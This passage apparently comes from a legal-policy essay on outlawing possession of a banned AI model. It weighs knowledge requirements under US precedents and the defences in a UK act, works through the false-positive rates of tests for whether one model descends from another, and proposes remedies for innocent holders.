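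If the researcher's mirror contains 1,000 models the size of M, it takes up 140 terabytes. The server that Wang and colleagues used could hash all of it in about six hours, but running the 100-task test on all 1,000 models would cost $5 million. The researcher could therefore comply with a ban on listed files in a day but could not afford to check for banned abilities.

The insurer can also make its supplier promise in the contract that the software contains nothing derived from M. If the promise is false, the insurer can sue for its losses and has some evidence of its own good faith. But the supplier may not know whether the promise is true, since it may have bought the model from somebody else.

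### What a prosecutor would have to prove about knowledge

American courts usually require proof that a defendant knew the facts that made an object illegal. The main precedent on possession is *Staples v. United States* (1994, on Justia). Staples owned an AR-15, a rifle that normally fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. Somebody had turned it into a machine gun by filing away a metal stop and fitting parts from a military rifle. Staples testified that it had never fired automatically while he had it. The trial judge told the jurors it was enough for Staples to have known that he had a dangerous device of a type likely to be regulated, and they convicted him.

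The Supreme Court reversed the conviction 7–2. The statute didn't mention knowledge, but the majority presumed that Congress had not meant to imprison people for up to ten years for innocent mistakes. Otherwise, someone who inherited a gun and left it in the attic could go to prison because a previous owner had modified it. Americans have long owned guns lawfully, so the Court distinguished guns from hand grenades, whose owners should expect strict regulation.

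AI models are more like guns than grenades because having one gives little warning of a crime. More than a million are available to the public, and most are harmless. If a ban on M carried a prison sentence and did not mention knowledge, a court would probably require proof that the defendant knew the model was M. But the majority in Staples v. United States called its holding narrow and recognized that Congress can remove the knowledge requirement by saying so. If the maximum penalty were a small fine, a court might be more willing to infer strict liability.

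Later that year, the US Supreme Court's *United States v. X-Citement Video, Inc., et al* (1994) applied the same presumption to a law against "knowingly" transporting, receiving or distributing sexual images of minors. Grammatically, "knowingly" applied only to those acts. The Court extended it to the performer's age, because age determined whether the conduct was a crime. The case did not concern simple possession, but its reasoning would help the novelist. A law against "knowingly possessing a banned model" should require more than knowing that the computer has a writing program.

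*McFadden v. United States* (2015) is the closest precedent for unlisted variants. McFadden supplied a video store with "bath salts", powders with effects similar to cocaine's, and the government charged him with distributing analogues of controlled drugs. According to the opinion on FindLaw, prosecutors can prove knowledge in either of two ways:

- The defendant knew that the substance was controlled, even without knowing what it was.
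- The defendant knew the features that made it an analogue, even without knowing that the law controlled it.

For an AI model, the first route would cover a buyer who pays a stranger for "one of the banned ones" without asking which. Knowing that the download breaches some other rule, such as a software licence, should not be enough, because the Court rejected the government's argument that a defendant need only know that a drug is illegal or regulated under some law.

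Under the second route, what the holder would have to know depends on the definition. If the law banned descendants, the holder would have to know that somebody had made the model from M's weights. If it banned students, the holder would have to know that the developer had used M's answers to teach the model the prohibited ability. Under a compute threshold, the holder would have to know how much compute was used to train the model, and under a purpose test, what the maker wanted the model to do. Few people who merely download a model know any of these things.

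Capability is harder still to know, even for someone who uses the model every day. Firing an automatic weapon makes its nature obvious, as the majority in *Staples* noted. But if the insurer's model completes 8 of 12 long jobs, the insurer still doesn't know that the model exceeds a 50% limit, because a model exactly at the limit would do at least that well about 19% of the time. A workable rule would require proof that the holder knew of an official test result above the limit.

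The majority in *McFadden* reasoned that someone who knows he has heroin is guilty even if he doesn't know that the law lists heroin. Chief Justice Roberts disagreed with this part of the opinion, replying that many drugs are much less familiar. For example, a person may not know that the cough suppressant hydrocodone is controlled but dextromethorphan, another cough suppressant, is not. His objection is even stronger for AI models, because there are far more of them and most people don't recognize their names. A legislator could adopt his view by requiring proof that the holder knew the model was banned, though this would also excuse people who deliberately avoided finding out.

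Prosecution is still possible under a knowledge requirement. Keeney (1996), in *Application of Staples v. United States*, told federal prosecutors to prove that defendants knew the relevant features of any weapon covered by the same firearms law, even a feature as visible as a short barrel. His model jury instruction lets them prove this with circumstantial evidence. For M, that could include renamed files, a deleted model card or messages about avoiding detection. American courts also generally treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, so the insurer could not safely ignore a warning from its own engineers.

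### Fair notice and models that become illegal later

Criminal laws also have to be clear about what they prohibit. The Court in *McFadden* observed that a knowledge requirement reduces concerns about vague wording. The requirement works if the holder can know some definite fact, such as that the supplier started from M. It helps much less with terms like "substantially similar to M" or "easily modified", because two experts with all the facts could still disagree about whether a model qualifies.

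If the limit comes from a classified benchmark, like the one in President Trump's June order, an ordinary holder cannot know that a model exceeds it. A prosecutor who had to prove the holder knew this would lose unless the government had told the holder. The government could give fair notice without revealing the benchmark's tasks by publishing the names and hashes of models that exceed the limit and by writing to known holders of other copies.

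Possession can become a crime long after a download. On 6 November 2026 it became an offence in England and Wales to possess certain kinds of pornography, including realistic images of strangulation. The Ministry of Justice's guidance on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, published three weeks earlier, explains that "possession is a continuing act", so people who already had such images needed to delete them permanently before that date. The ministry says possession generally means custody or control, which could include files in a cloud account. If a court took the same view of models, the insurer would have to search its backups as well as its servers.

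American law allows this too. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a man had bought alcohol legally before Georgia banned possessing it. The Supreme Court upheld the ban against him because it punished only keeping the alcohol after the ban.

A capability limit gives less warning than a law with a start date. The developer's model became illegal when the agency changed its testing program, and someone who had downloaded a copy two years earlier would have no reason to look for the new result. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a woman who had not known that Los Angeles required people with felony convictions to register with the police. She had done nothing except stay in the city. Courts have applied the decision narrowly, but someone whose old download became illegal without notice could reasonably cite it.

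### The defences in section 72

Section 72, the UK ban on models made or adapted for producing child abuse images, takes the opposite approach to *Staples*. The prosecution does not have to prove that the holder knew what the model was, but the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives defendants several defences, which they have to "prove". In English law this normally means showing that the defence is more likely than not to be true, although courts sometimes read the word as requiring only enough evidence to raise the issue.

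One defence covers people who received the model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. This makes sense for unwanted email attachments but fits the four innocent holders poorly. The researcher set up the mirror, and the insurer ordered the software. The novelist could argue that she asked for a writing program, not the model inside it, but a court might decide that she asked for everything in the package.

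All of them would have a better chance with the defence for people who neither knew what they had nor had cause to suspect it. The requirement that they had no cause to suspect makes this defence stricter than the American rule. Suppose a newspaper reports that the insurer's supplier has been using M, and the insurer's managers honestly fail to notice the report. They would lack the knowledge required under the reasoning in *Staples*, but a court applying a law like section 72 could find that they had cause to suspect, and convict the company. Directors and managers are also personally liable if the company commits the offence with their consent or connivance.

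Section 72 does not expressly give people time to delete a model after they discover what it is. The "unreasonable time" rule protects only people who never asked for the model. A prosecutor would be unlikely to charge the researcher for the ten minutes between finding a banned file and deleting it, but a company might need weeks to replace software that depends on one. A ban on M should state how long an innocent holder has to delete the model after learning what it is.

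Internet companies have better protection. A hosting company commits no offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it and removed the file promptly after finding out. The Act also protects companies that only carry traffic or keep temporary copies to speed up delivery. The Act frames these protections as limits on the offence and does not expressly require the company to prove them. The researcher's mirror probably does not qualify as a host, because the researcher chose to copy the files and no user uploaded them.

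It is unclear when a host counts as "knowing". Lord Hanson proposed replacing "obtaining actual knowledge" with "knowing", the word now in the Act, and called this a minor drafting change, according to a UK Parliament amendment paper. A court order would surely be enough, but an anonymous complaint or an automated match might not be. This matters for M because automated tests of whether one model descends from another are sometimes wrong.

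### What is missing for researchers

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has no general defence for research. The Act does allow a "legitimate reason" defence for possessing the newly banned pornography, and for abuse manuals in Scotland. A researcher with an abuse-image generator would instead have to prove that the purpose was to prevent, detect or investigate crime. That might cover work on detecting the generator's images, but probably not a study of how merging changes a model's abilities.

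The government's main answer is a separate defence for authorised testers. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that the Secretary of State can authorise people to test whether a technology was made to produce illegal material or could produce it. The regulations governing this testing can set conditions and fees, and can make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions. Parliament has to approve the regulations but not each authorisation. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gives AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of possible testers.

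This arrangement makes sense for models that produce abuse images, because few people need to handle them. M is an office assistant, and many more researchers would have reasons to study it. Some would want to measure its abilities, which resembles the testing the defence allows. Others might want to learn which weights produce its skill at long tasks, or to build better tests of descent. A research licence for M should cover those purposes too and be available to universities. Otherwise, only the authority's own examiners could be able to check whether its tests work.

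### Why an accurate test can accuse mostly innocent people

Those tests matter because an authority would probably use them to search public hubs. Suppose a hub hosts 2 million models, of which 500 truly descend from M. A test finds 99% of the descendants and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other models. The results are

true matches = 0.99 × 500 = 495

false matches = 0.001 × 1,999,500 ≈ 2,000.

Only about one in five flagged models (495 of about 2,495) is a descendant of M. The test rarely flags a lawful model, but lawful models outnumber descendants 4,000 to one.

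The same test is much better evidence when there are other reasons for suspicion. If messages on a suspect's phone already make it 50% likely that a file came from M, a match raises the probability to 0.495 ÷ (0.495 + 0.0005), or 99.9%. A prosecutor should therefore not tell a jury that a 0.1% error rate means a 0.1% chance of innocence, because that chance also depends on why the police tested the file.

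For 95% of the matches on the hub to be correct, the test could make no more than about 26 false matches, an error rate of 1 in 77,000. To show with 95% confidence that a test is this reliable, testers would have to run it on about 230,000 lawful models without a single error.

A second test could help, but only if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its errors are independent, about 490 true matches and 2 false ones remain. But both tests are likely to misclassify the same models, such as lawful fine-tunes of L and models made with M's recipe. If the second test wrongly confirms half of the first test's false matches, 1,000 false matches remain, and two in three flagged models are still lawful.

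An average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose the hub has 20,000 lawful fine-tunes of L and all 2,000 false matches are among them. The test then wrongly flags 10% of L's lawful fine-tunes, so a developer who works with L faces 100 times the advertised risk of a false match.

Hosts may also remove far more than a test flags. When the pornography offences took effect in November, Clips4Sale, a site that sells adult videos, hid many of its videos from British customers as a precaution. Cole (2026), in *UK Sex Workers Wake Up to Sites Purging Their Content*, reports that one creator lost 392 of her 506 videos and another had 198 left of 900. The site had emailed creators the day before, and promised to restore videos it reviewed and cleared. The creators Cole describes believed their work was lawful, but no court had ruled on it.

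A model hub would have a similar incentive. It would lose little by removing a lawful model but could be prosecuted for keeping a banned one, so it might hide every model that resembles M, including L and all its fine-tunes. The law could reduce this incentive by protecting hosts that leave a model online while they investigate an uncertain match, as long as they meet a deadline.

### Remedies for innocent holders

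A grace period helps people who can find out that the ban affects them. American owners of bump stocks had 90 days to destroy or surrender them. That would be plenty for the novelist, who can uninstall a program in minutes. It might not be enough for the insurer, since DoorDash expected that replacing one of its Chinese models could take up to six months. The period should start when the authority lists a model or, if the model isn't on a public list, when the authority notifies the holder. It should apply only to possession, because if making and supplying copies also remained legal, people could spend the grace period distilling M.

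Surrender without penalty works differently for files than for guns, because someone who hands over a copy of M may have kept another. The main benefit would be that the insurer could name its supplier without admitting to a crime. The law should also let the insurer send the authority a copy before deleting its own, since the file may be the best evidence against the supplier.

A civil order could come before any criminal charge. The authority would tell the holder which file is banned and why, and set a date for deleting it. Ignoring the order would be a crime, and knowledge would be easy to prove because the holder had received the order. However, someone who had knowingly kept a banned model could also avoid prosecution by deleting it after the warning. The law could limit this by allowing immediate prosecution of people who knowingly make or supply banned models, or who hide them.

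A public register would let people check a model before they use it. The holder would submit a hash or fingerprint of the model and learn whether it matches a banned one. A holder who is told there is no match should have a defence until the authority corrects the answer or the holder learns in some other way that the model is banned. This would protect the insurer far better than a supplier's promise.

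But an evader could also use the register, by altering a copy of M and checking it until it no longer matched. This hardly matters for hashes, which are easy to avoid anyway. For fingerprints, the authority could limit the number of queries and require users to identify themselves, although an evader could recruit other people to submit queries.

Developers whose models appear on the register by mistake need a way to appeal. Because only one match in five is correct, the authority should not list a model because of an automated test alone. If an examiner needed two days to review each of the 2,495 matches, about 23 examiners could finish in a year. Giving every flagged model the 100-task test would cost about $12.5 million and would also identify many harmless descendants. These costs are modest for a national government, and much lower than the cost of making thousands of developers prove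 their innocence separately.

Users as well as developers should be able to appeal, because the person who uploaded a model may be anonymous or have lost interest in it. The authority should have to disclose which test produced the match and how often that test gives wrong results for similar models. While the appeal is pending, holders could keep the model but not distribute it. If the authority loses, it should correct the register and notify hosts, since those that removed the model as a precaution may otherwise never restore it.
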